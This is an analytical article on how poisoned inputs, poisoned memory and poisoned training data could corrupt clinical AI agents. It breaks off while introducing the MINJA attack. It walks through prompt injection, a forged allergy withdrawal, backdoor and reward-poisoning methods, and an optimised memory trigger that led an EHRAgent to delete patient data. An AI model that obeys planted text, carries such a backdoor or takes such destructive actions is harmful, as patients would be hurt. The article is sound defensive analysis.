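# Poisoning risks in AI agents that carry out clinical tasks

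## How clinical agents work and where poisoned input enters

A clinical agent is a language-model system that performs a health-care task over several steps by calling tools, reading the results and acting on them. It may look up a patient's lab results, draft a note or prepare a drug order. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of its output into actions in other systems.

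Most of what a clinical agent reads comes from the hospital's own staff, other clinics, the patient, guideline publishers or the open web. Anyone who can insert false or malicious text, called a poisoned input, into this material may be able to steer what the agent does. Poisoned inputs leave the model itself unchanged, unlike training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the data a model learns from.

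### The agent loop

A chatbot can answer a question in one pass, whereas an agent works in a loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages. The agent takes in the task, retrieves relevant material, reasons about it, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result and reflects on its own output. Simple agents skip planning and reflection, and do nearly all of their work by repeatedly choosing a tool call, running it and reading the result.

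A tool call is a structured request, written by the model as text, that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a request for this patient's laboratory results since May. The model cannot query the database itself, so the surrounding software runs the request and adds the answer to the conversation. The model then produces its next step from the conversation so far.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford test of agents on physicians' tasks, uses an agent with a loop of this kind, written in about 300 lines of code. At every step, the model receives a general prompt, the task instruction and the complete message history, including all earlier tool results. A sentence returned by the third tool call is therefore still in the model's input when it writes the order at the thirtieth.

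### What the loop draws on

The electronic health record (EHR) is the digital patient record that an agent reads and may write to. Software usually accesses it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common standard that divides the record into typed pieces, such as a Condition for a diagnosis, an Observation for a laboratory value or vital sign, a MedicationRequest for a drug order, and a DocumentReference for a note. Software uses separate requests to search for these pieces and to create new ones.

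The FHIR standard constrains the format of clinical data but doesn't ensure that the data is true. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a health-care language model, found that the main problem in failed writes to a FHIR server was orders rejected for a missing field or wrong code. The server accepts a false order if its fields are complete and its codes are valid. A clinical note is free text inside a structured record, so the model receives whatever was written there unchanged, unless the software truncates it.

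Guidelines and hospital protocols usually reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a knowledge base for passages that resemble the question and gives the model the best matches as context for its answer. Because the search measures similarity of topic, a forged guideline on the right drug can match as well as the real one, or better if its author wrote it to match likely questions.

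An agent's memory stores past cases or notes, which the agent retrieves as examples for new tasks. The message history normally ends with the task, but a memory entry remains, so an entry from one patient's case can be retrieved during another's. Agents can also use outside tools, such as web search, drug databases and other companies' applications, which return answers from systems the hospital does not run.

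### What agents can do, and what hospitals use them for

PhysicianBench is fairly representative of what researchers now ask clinical agents to do. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor asks a specialist a question, and its patient data come from de-identified Stanford records. The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record for demographics, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, notes and existing requests for tests or referrals. Four write to the record by creating medication orders, requests for tests and referrals, appointments and messages, and one saves files. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, and scripts check afterwards whether the right order exists in the record.

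The best of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three of its runs. These were models available in April 2026, so the figure is a reading from that spring. On shorter work agents do much better. MedAgentBench is an older test made up mostly of single steps such as retrieving one laboratory value or placing one order. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* gave its best early score as 69.67%; by July 2026 *Cura 1T* reported 94.0%. (The two results are less far apart than they look. Steps that each succeed 94% of the time, and fail independently, all succeed together only about 48% of the time over a run of twelve.)

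An agent that can place a single order correctly 94% of the time can also place a single wrong order for an attacker, who may need nothing more. When an agent fails half of its long tasks without being attacked, an attack is hard to notice because the bad plan it causes looks like the others.

GPT-5.5 came out ahead of the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, because it made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better and kept closer to the literal data in the chart, whereas Opus 4.6 sometimes stated things that the chart contradicted. Keeping close to the chart is an improvement when the chart is right. If someone has tampered with the chart, a model that follows it closely carries the error forward, and reading more of it gives the model more chances to come across the false data. The benchmark's prompt includes the instruction to "base your clinical reasoning on the actual patient data retrieved",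 which is sound advice but also what someone who planted false data would want the model to do.

Hospitals are deploying agents more cautiously than the benchmarks might suggest. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported a survey of 250 health-industry officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey was commissioned by Imprivata, which sells digital security, and covered agents of every kind. Executives who spoke to the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review for *Health systems scale AI agents* described mostly administrative work, such as sorting IT tickets, answering staff questions and rescheduling appointments. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and an executive at Northwestern Medicine said high-stakes clinical use was in its "first inning".

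Many tools fall in between, though, and they are moving closer to acting on the patient's chart. By August 2026, more than 300 organisations were using patient-record summaries from Epic, the largest American supplier of EHR software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes an agent at Advocate Health that condenses a patient's history, medications and progress notes for pharmacists who verify drug orders. In February 2026 Oracle Health, a rival supplier, extended its agent to create orders for tests, prescriptions and referrals during visits, and two days later Epic released a tool that suggests orders (Becker's Hospital Review, *CIOs weigh opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI*). An Epic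 executive still called that tool "more of a passive scribe" in TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). Another Epic tool reads chest X-ray reports, enters incidental findings in the record and schedules the follow-up appointment, as Epic's chief medical officer explained in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*.

Shahriar and colleagues sort agents by how much authority they have. Level 0 agents only make recommendations, while Level 3 agents run a task end to end with little or no human involvement. Between them are copilots and agents that need approval at critical points. Most of these hospital tools seem to fall in the lower half of the scale, with a clinician between the agent and the patient, though Utah's AI system for renewing prescriptions goes further. How much the clinician protects the patient depends on what the clinician can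 check.

### A falsely withdrawn allergy

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a severe penicillin allergy comes into hospital with an infection, and the hospital's chart lists the allergy. The admitting doctor asks an agent to reconcile her medications, which means comparing the drugs she takes at home, those other clinics have listed and those the hospital is about to give, then proposing a corrected list and any new orders.

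The agent searches her diagnoses, medication orders and documents. The documents include a discharge summary from another hospital. Someone with access to that hospital's system has added a false statement to the summary, saying that testing has ruled out her penicillin allergy. The statement doesn't look odd, because doctors do remove penicillin allergies from patients' records after testing, often correctly.

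The agent now has two conflicting entries. It favors the outside one, as a conscientious junior doctor might well do, because that entry is newer and includes a reason. In its draft, the agent marks the allergy as withdrawn and proposes a penicillin-type antibiotic because that is a usual choice for her infection.

The doctor then reviews the draft. Some tools make this easier. The chart-review tool described in TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* attaches citations to its answers, and clicking one opens the original entry. Here it would open the discharge summary that contains the false statement. The doctor could tell from this that the agent did not make the claim up, but not whether the claim is true. To check that, the doctor would have to find the test result, phone the other hospital or ask the patient.

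If the doctor signs instead, the false information enters the hospital's own records. The allergy disappears from the hospital's list, so order-checking software that compares new prescriptions against that list can no longer warn about it. The admission note repeats the withdrawal and carries a local doctor's signature. The pharmacist on the next shift reads that note, as does any agent that later summarises the chart, and the next hospital that receives her records may read it too. By then, correcting the original summary would not correct the copies.

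Epic's summaries already draw on Care Everywhere, its network for exchanging records between organisations, so poisoned input could enter through outside notes. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that 68% of surveyed users said summaries with those notes had shown them new patient information they would not otherwise have found. This is a real benefit, but readers are badly placed to doubt information they would not have found themselves.

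How far such an error spreads depends on the agent's tools. PhysicianBench has no separate tool for allergies; in a published run, an allergy to anti-inflammatory drugs appears in a list of 47 conditions. The agent can order a drug but cannot edit that list, so the false withdrawal would spread through the order and the written plan. In the same run, a wrong premise spread without an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a patient's secondary adrenal insufficiency for the primary form, recommended a drug that is not indicated for her condition, and carried the error into the final note.

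### Why a model does not keep data and instructions apart

The false allergy statement contains no instructions, but other planted text can. Agents are vulnerable to such instructions in a way that older software largely is not. A well-built database program receives commands and data through separate channels, so it treats a surname that looks like a command as data. A language model receives the system prompt, the doctor's request and the text of a discharge summary through one channel, as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and computes what comes next from the whole sequence.

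The input sequence contains markers that label one part as the user's request and another as a tool result, and developers train models to give the user's request more weight. But the markers are themselves part of the input, and the model learned this preference from examples. The preference usually holds, but no separate mechanism enforces it when it fails.

This is harder in medicine because clinical documents are full of instructions that the agent should act on. For example, a specialist may write to request a repeat potassium test in a week, or a hospital doctor may write in a discharge summary that the next doctor should stop a drug. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be useless for much of the work, so it has to judge which instructions belong to the patient's care, using the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

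In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never talks to the agent plants instructions in something it reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), a general practitioner's warning to colleagues, describes a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's files and messages. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak personal information to the sender without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and stated that it had affected no customers. Armitage worried because general practices want agents to process incoming letters, which an attacker could send as easily as an email.

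### Instructions and falsehoods, in-task and out-of-task

A planted instruction works only if the model obeys someone it shouldn't, but a planted falsehood works even when the model obeys only its legitimate user. In the allergy case, the agent competently does just what the doctor asked, but it acts on a false premise. The two attacks call for different defences. A filter that searches documents for text addressed to an AI system has some chance of catching an instruction, but it will miss a false allergy statement, which reads like thousands of true ones. Training a model to resist injected commands doesn't help with false statements either. A second source or a check on who wrote the entry would catch the false allergy statement.

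The other distinction is between in-task and out-of-task effects. An in-task effect corrupts the work the agent was asked to do, such as a diagnosis, a dose or a reconciled medication list. An out-of-task effect makes the agent do something else, such as disclose a patient's data or send a message nobody requested. The Copilot flaw was out-of-task. Limiting an agent's tools can prevent much out-of-task harm, since an agent that cannot send messages cannot send a patient's chart to a stranger. Such limits do much less against in-task effects, because an agent that reconciles medications must be able to propose changes to them.

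Instructions and falsehoods can each have effects inside or outside the task. An instruction can have an in-task effect, for instance by telling the agent to leave a drug interaction out of its summary. A falsehood can have an out-of-task effect, as when a forged note claims that a relative has consent to receive results and the agent sends them while doing a different task. This last combination seems the hardest to achieve, because the agent needs its own reason to act on the claim.

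### Who can write what an agent reads

Discussions of AI security often distinguish attackers who can see a model's internal weights from those who can only send it queries. For agents, Shahriar and colleagues add other kinds of access, including writing to memory, publishing content that the agent will retrieve, and controlling a tool. Across the 274 papers in their survey, most attacks succeeded without any view inside the model. An attacker therefore mainly needs a way to write something the agent will read, and many people have one in the course of ordinary health care.

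| Who | What they can write | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Portal messages, intake answers, uploaded documents, words spoken to an AI scribe | An ordinary patient account or an appointment |
| Outside clinic | Discharge summaries, letters and medication lists that arrive through record exchange | A login at the sending clinic, legitimate or stolen; none at the receiving hospital |
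| Staff account | Notes, allergy and problem lists, orders; with wider rights, local policies or agent memory | An insider's login or a stolen one |
| Guideline publisher | Documents in the knowledge base behind RAG | Editing rights at the publisher, or a way to get a forged document into the collection |
| Website owner | Pages that the agent opens during a search | A website, or permission to post on someone else's; the agent must have web access and pick the page |
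| Tool vendor | Tool results, and the descriptions from which the model learns what a tool does | A connection to the hospital's agent, or control of a vendor that has one |

The sources that are easiest to poison tend to affect the fewest patients. A patient needs no stolen password to write into a chart, but can normally write only into his or her own, so false entries mostly endanger that patient. Still, someone who wants a controlled drug has a motive to falsify the chart, and an injected instruction might make the agent access other patients' data if its permissions allow it. A guideline publisher is much harder to compromise, but one altered dosing table could affect every patient for whom the agent consults it.

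Clinical agents are nonetheless taking in more input from patients. In Epic's redesigned visit, which Fierce Healthcare described as live at Ochsner Health, one assistant talks with the patient beforehand, then works with the clinician's assistant on a list of topics for the doctor. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also includes the patient interview in its tests as another tool call, so the model receives a patient's account of his symptoms through the same interface as his laboratory values. The channel from outside clinics is already enormous, with organisations that use Epic exchanging 9 billion records in a year.

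Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported that in October 2026 Epic launched a feature that lets its agents read from third-party applications and perform tasks in them. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, reported that the following month OpenAI expanded agents that operate health-record systems and insurers' portals, with referrals and prior authorisations among the first uses. If an agent works from what is on the screen, any text that someone can get onto the screen is a possible input, including text in a comment field that nobody thought of as a data source.

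A hospital can go through a table like this one for each agent it knows about. But in the Imprivata survey, 72% of the officials said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval, and probably nobody has asked who can write to those.

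## Poisoned training data compared with poisoned agent inputs

People who warn about clinical agents sometimes cite figures from research on training data, where poisoning either 0.001 percent of a dataset or 250 documents has been enough to change how a model behaves. In those experiments, the attacker changed what a model learned and did not give false notes to an agent while it was working, so the figures apply only partly to clinical agents.

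### False medical articles in a training set

Training adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, as the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. If enough of that text repeats the same false claim, the model learns the claim too.

In a 2025 Nature Medicine paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how much false text it takes to poison a language model's medical answers. They used the Pile, a public training set that includes medical papers from PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 medical articles with AI within 24 hours. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles, harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. An attacker could not rely on such a small rise to hurt a particular patient, because most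 answers would not change, but the harm could add up in a model that answers millions of questions.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US government's patient-safety network, describes the attack as a simulation. A real attacker would have to post the articles online and wait for a web crawler to collect them. According to NYU Langone, the team's hospital, the researchers showed that someone could hide a fabricated study on brain surgery without anaesthesia in a web page's code, where human visitors would not see it. A crawler could still pick it up, and so could an agent that opened the page during a search. In the agent's case, the text would work as a poisoned input even if no model had been trained on it.

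The most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoned ones, probably because the questions cover all of medicine, so a model can be wrong about vaccines and still score well.

The team's defence checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It compares their medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in a simulation. Any such checker will also flag some harmless answers. These would probably make up a larger share of its flags in ordinary use, because harmful answers are rarer there than in a test built around poisoned models.

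This checker would probably miss the falsely withdrawn penicillin allergy. The agent in that case proposed a usual antibiotic for the patient's infection, which agrees with general medical knowledge. The proposal was wrong because of her allergy, and a knowledge graph contains no facts about individual patients.

### Why the number of documents matters more than the share

For a large model, 0.001 percent of the training data is a lot of text. Models with more parameters (weights) usually train on more data, so an attack that needs a fixed share of the data gets harder as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attacks they tested did not need a fixed share.

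Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Thirty-six of them got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, got half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

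The researchers measured the effect by comparing the model's output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for models of every size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The attack with 250 documents worked about equally well across model sizes, even though those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, a more than 20-fold difference.

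The pattern held for other behaviours. When Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, they could make a trigger switch its output from English to German, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. There, the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of learning steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour, but they leave that for further work.

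This should worry anyone who curates training data, but it applies less directly to clinical agents. The backdoor in the largest experiment made the model write gibberish, and an agent that suddenly did so would alarm its users before it hurt many patients. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first stage of training. They did not settle whether more complex backdoors, such as one that makes an agent take malicious actions in specific contexts, need more data. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that a model gets before release. Earlier work suggests that gibberish backdoors can, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the team describes the findings so far as inconclusive. Their own language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

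A model may need more than 250 documents to learn some false medical claims. A trigger phrase normally appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it. But accurate articles on vaccines contradict false claims about them, so the proportion of poisoned documents may well matter in that case.

### Eight scenarios for hospitals

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) applied results like these to health care. They reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and used them to construct eight hypothetical attacks, but carried out no attacks themselves.

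Three of the scenarios target particular kinds of AI. In the first, an insider adds 250 to 300 doctored images to the archive used to retrain a pneumonia detector, so that it misses the disease in a chosen group of patients. In the second, someone biases the feedback used to train a decision-support model, which then favours certain drugs. In the third, an insider adds fake feedback to the training of an agent that schedules operating rooms, and the agent learns to favour certain providers.

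The other attacks go through shared systems and records. In one, a hospital corrupts a model that many hospitals train jointly without pooling their data (federated learning). In another, a group of fake patients recites scripted symptoms to AI scribes. In others, insiders falsify the historical records used to train models for organ allocation or for intensive-care triage in a crisis. The attack with the widest reach poisons a medical model at its vendor and affects 50 to 200 institutions.

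Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in each of eight scenarios, and the ratings are lower than a reader of the abstract would expect. Five are medium, which means that studies in related fields support them, and three are low. None is high, a rating they reserve for scenarios that health-care studies directly support. The preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), presented the same scenarios without ratings.

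They also use expert judgment to estimate how long each attack would go unnoticed. They give three to six months for the scheduling agent, six to twelve months for the pneumonia detector and three to five years for organ allocation. Their reasoning for the long delays is plausible. A poisoned detector that fails one demographic group looks like one with an ordinary bias, and with only about 40,000 transplants a year in the United States, it takes years to see a pattern in who survives. None of the eight attacks is a documented incident, so the estimates can't be compared with measured delays. The preprint wrongly described the range as "observed across different attack types", and the journal version dropped that description.

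Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care AI system whatever the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60 percent. The upper part of that range fits what Souly and colleagues found, but the lower end doesn't, at least for a model's initial training, where 100 poisoned documents failed.

A bigger problem is that most rows of the evidence table name a clinical use where the result might apply but had not been tested. The application domain column has entries such as clinical documentation and clinical decision support, while the study conditions column lists standard language-processing datasets, general image collections, simulated environments and "some medical imaging datasets".

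Their explanation of the fixed number is also doubtful for language models. They reason that a model typically goes over its training data three to five times, so 250 samples give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning runs that went over the data only once.

Abtahi was more careful in an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), where he said that 100 to 500 samples can be enough "in some settings". He also said the scenarios are meant to help hospitals prevent attacks before real incidents occur.

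### Have researchers confirmed attacks on clinical agents?

Early in the journal version of their paper, Abtahi and colleagues state that researchers have confirmed the feasibility of attacks on several kinds of AI, including emerging agentic systems that assist with clinical tasks on their own. For the agentic systems, they cite *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a general survey of large models published more than a year before ChatGPT. The survey reports no experiment in which a clinical agent was attacked, so it can support the view that such systems might be vulnerable but can't confirm that attacks on them are feasible.

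They later write that an attacker can manipulate an agent's behaviour by modifying EHR data, which is a clear example of a poisoned input. Their source is *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), in which Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection against general-purpose applications built on language models, not health-record systems. The method could well work through a patient's chart too, since a model reads a clinical note the same way it reads a web page, but that is an inference that still needs to be tested.

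Greshake and colleagues also left the training data alone, so their result is no evidence for data poisoning as Abtahi and colleagues define it. In their limitations section, the latter say that they deliberately restricted the analysis to training and fine-tuning, with limited coverage of inference-time attacks, meaning attacks on a model already in use. The most relevant attacks on clinical agents are therefore the ones they hardly examined. (The claim may still be true on other evidence, since researchers have attacked health-record agents directly, for instance through agent memory.)

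### Agents that learn from rewards

The case of the scheduling agent has better experimental support, though the experiments use "agent" in a different sense. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) attacked reinforcement-learning agents. Such an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that bring the most total reward. It need not contain a language model.

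In their attack, someone has broken into the computer on which the agent trains. After the agent finishes a practice run, the attacker picks a small share of the recorded steps, adds a trigger pattern to what the agent observed in them, and rewrites the rewards. Earlier attackers had paid a fixed bonus for the action they wanted and a fixed penalty for any other. That can fail, because the agent also takes later rewards into account, and these may outweigh the bonus. Rathbun and colleagues cancel the later rewards out. At a step with the trigger, the reward becomes

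R′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent takes the attacker's chosen action a⁺ and 0 if it takes another. V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards, and γ is the discount it applies to future rewards. When the agent calculates an action's value, it adds γV(s′) to the reward, so the two γV(s′) terms cancel, leaving only the 1 or 0. The agent's best choice is therefore a⁺ whenever it sees the trigger, whatever happens afterwards. A matching correction to the previous step's reward keeps the agent's ordinary behaviour intact.

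The attacker cannot know V exactly and estimates it from the finished practice run. With this estimate, the trigger produced the chosen action 100 percent of the time in six simulated tasks, including Atari games, driving and Bitcoin trading. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents earned at least 96.5 percent of what a clean agent earned, so a developer who looked only at performance would have seen little wrong.

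The insider in the operating-room scenario is in a much weaker position than the attackers in Rathbun and colleagues' study, who have access to training infrastructure. Abtahi and colleagues assume that their attackers have no such access, and their scheduling scenario involves no trigger. For attacks of this type, they list 150 to 300 poisoned samples and a success rate of 65 to 80 percent. These figures don't match the main results of the study they cite, where the success rate is 100 percent and the poison is measured as a share of observations. A system that learns from feedback will presumably learn from false feedback too, but it is unknown how much false feedback it would take to corrupt an operating-room scheduler.

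### The two kinds of poisoning side by side

False rewards and false articles in training data cause harm by changing what the system learns, while a poisoned input causes harm when the agent reads it during a task.

| | Poisoned training data | Poisoned agent input |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The model's weights, by way of the examples or rewards it learns from | A record, guideline, web page, tool output or memory entry; the weights stay the same |
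| When | Before release, or in later fine-tuning and retraining | While the agent is in use |
| Access needed | A way into the training data, such as a website that crawlers visit, an image archive or a feedback system | A way to write something the agent will read, which may be an ordinary patient account |
| Amount needed | 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor; 2,000 articles for a 4.8 percent rise in harmful content | Possibly a single item, if the agent finds it and relies on it |
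| Persistence | Until someone replaces or retrains the model; further clean training may weaken it | Until someone removes the item and its copies; an entry that only one task uses may have no later effect |
| Who is affected | Potentially everyone whose care involves the model, or only cases that contain the trigger | Patients whose tasks draw on the item: one for a chart entry, many for a guideline |
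| How a hospital finds it | Tests aimed at the specific fault, checks on answers, or patterns in patient outcomes; general benchmarks can miss it | A second source, the history of who edited the entry, or a log of what the agent read |
| How to undo it | Go back to a clean model or train a new one, then review past decisions | Remove the item and its copies, then review the orders and notes that relied on it |
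| Harm without a human step | None from a model that only writes text; inside an agent, whatever its tools allow | Whatever the agent's tools allow, such as a wrong order, a changed record or disclosed data |

An attacker targeting a particular patient would choose to poison the agent's inputs. A false chart entry can take effect the same week, whereas a false article has to get into the training set, survive any filtering and later training, and then happen to affect that patient's case. Poisoning training data suits an attacker who wants to discredit a vendor or harm a whole group of people and is willing to wait.

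Poisoned training data and poisoned inputs also need different defences. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models on the same cases and having staff investigate systematic disagreements. They acknowledge that they have not validated the method, but it could plausibly expose one poisoned model among clean ones. It would do much less against a forged discharge summary, because all the models would read the same forgery and might well agree.

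### When one kind leads to the other

An agent can contain a model that someone has already tampered with. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes PoisonGPT, an open model altered to spread misinformation when certain words came up. Its makers put it on Hugging Face, a public library of models, to show how easily someone could download it without knowing it had been altered. They edited the model's weights directly, which does the same kind of damage as poisoning its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false facts into a medical model and found that the errors spread to related answers.

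A backdoor is easier to exploit in an agent than in a private chatbot, because an outsider can deliver the trigger through patient records. Suppose a model has learned to leave drug interactions out of its summaries whenever a harmless phrase appears. The attacker only has to get that phrase into a patient's chart, perhaps with a portal message. A filter for planted instructions would not flag the phrase, because it isn't an instruction, and a doctor who checked the message would find nothing false.

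A few hundred documents may not be enough to build such a backdoor. Souly and colleagues left agentic backdoors to future work, and omitting one kind of warning is a subtler behaviour than producing gibberish. In the vendor scenario, Abtahi and colleagues also assume that the backdoor survives when each hospital fine-tunes the model for its own use. They cite a study of backdoors designed to last through further training, so the backdoor could survive, but this is far from certain for a medical model that the attacker cannot test in each hospital.

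Poisoned records can also affect a model's weights when the model is trained on them. In the fake-patient scenario, 200 to 500 recruits book appointments over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, which AI scribes record accurately. The health system later retrains its clinical models on its records, of which the fake visits make up less than 0.1 percent. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that recruitment would cost $20,000 to $200,000. They rate their confidence in the scenario as low and list it as having no precedent. Until the retraining, the scripted histories are also poisoned inputs for any agent that opens those charts, but they do little harm in that role because the patients are only pretending to be ill.

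A single falsified record, such as the withdrawn penicillin allergy, would have little effect in retraining, but an agent could turn one poisoned input into many false records. If it relied on an altered dosing table for a year, it might write the same wrong dose into hundreds of charts, many of them signed by a doctor. A hospital that retrained its models on those charts would train them to repeat the error. This scenario is speculative, but an attacker would need to forge only one document and wouldn't need to create fake patients.

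## A health-records agent with a poisoned memory

Three research groups have poisoned the memory of health-records agents built on the EHRAgent design, with attack success rates ranging from 0 to 90 percent. Much of that variation comes from differences in the attacker's access and in the number of legitimate entries already in memory.

*EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent meant to let clinicians question a patient database without a data engineer. A clinician types a question in plain English, such as how long a patient's last stay in intensive care was. The agent writes Python code to find the answer, runs it, reads any error message and corrects the code, for up to ten rounds. With GPT-4 as its model, it correctly answered 59 percent of the questions on MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records with 26 tables and 46,000 patients, and 53 percent on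 eICU, a similar collection from several hospitals.

Before it writes any code, the agent searches its memory for the four past questions most similar to the new one and adds them to the model's input, each with the code that solved it. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one question into another. Language models tend to follow worked examples closely, and these examples made EHRAgent more accurate. Without the memory, it answered only 52 percent of the MIMIC-III questions correctly.

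The memory therefore stores methods, and a poisoned entry pairs a question with a bad method. It causes harm when the model copies that method for a new question. A clinician may well not notice the error. The agent's code ran for 86 percent of the MIMIC-III questions but gave a correct answer for only 59 percent, so about a quarter of the questions ended in a wrong answer that looked finished. The error would be visible in the code, but the agent's users hoped to avoid reading it.

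### Planted examples and an optimised trigger

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can write a few entries directly into the agent's memory. Their attack, AgentPoison, uses these entries to create a backdoor without changing the model's weights. The attacker takes some ordinary questions, adds a short trigger to each, attaches a harmful solution and stores the result. When a later question contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve the planted entries and copy them.

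They gave EHRAgent a different kind of search, in which an embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers that marks a point in space. Questions with similar content land near each other, and the agent retrieves the entries nearest to the new question. The attacker then looks for the trigger x that solves this problem:

minimise L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

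L_uni gets smaller as questions with the trigger move away from the clusters of ordinary questions. L_cpt gets smaller as the questions with the trigger move closer to one another, and λ sets the weight of L_cpt. A good trigger therefore puts its questions in a small, separate region where the nearest entries are the attacker's. The two conditions keep L_tar below one limit, so that the model is likely to take the harmful action once it has the planted examples, and L_coh below another, so that the question still reads naturally.

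For EHRAgent, the harmful action was deleting a patient's data. The original memory started with only four entries, and nearly every attack that Chen and colleagues tried worked on so small a store, so they added 700 entries from successful runs. Then they planted two. (The paper gives its poisoning rate as under 0.1 percent, but two in about 700 is nearly 0.3 percent.)

With GPT-3.5 as the model, the search returned only planted entries for 98.9 percent of the questions with the trigger. In those cases, the model's reasoning called for the deletion 97.9 percent of the time. The end-to-end rate, which counts the deletion command itself, was 58.3 percent. Accuracy on questions without the trigger was 72.9 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for an unattacked agent.

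In their abstract, Chen and colleagues report an average attack success rate of more than 80 percent, but that figure matches the retrieval rate across their three agents, which also include a driving agent and a question-answering agent. The average end-to-end rate was 63 percent. This figure is also hard to interpret, because they define it as a share of all test questions but discuss it as a share of the cases in which the model had already chosen the harmful action. The difference is small for GPT-3.5, since the second reading gives about 56 percent of all questions. Llama 3 called for the deletion only 21.5 percent of the time, so the attack succeeded on 66 percent of all questions under the first reading but 14 percent under the second.

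One simple countermeasure is to have a model reword each question before the agent searches its memory. This lowered the attack's end-to-end success rate on EHRAgent to 17.0 percent. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as resilient to rewording, but the comparison in their main text covers only the other two agents.

This attack seems hard to carry out on a hospital. The attacker needs to write to the agent's memory, and Chen and colleagues suggest doing so through an outside company that hosts it or through an open source such as Wikipedia. The open-source route doesn't fit EHRAgent, which fills its memory with its own solved cases. The trigger also has to appear in a question, and no doctor will type it by chance. Deletion is outside the agent's task, so the hospital could prevent it by giving the agent an account without deletion rights.

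### Poisoning the memory by asking questions

A year later, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented MINJA, an attack that needs neither kind of access. The attacker is an ordinary user who can ask the agent questions and read its answers, but cannot edit the memory or change what other people ask. The main assumption is that all users share one memory, which is a natural way to build such an agent because a nurse's earlier question and its answer can help the agent answer a doctor's.

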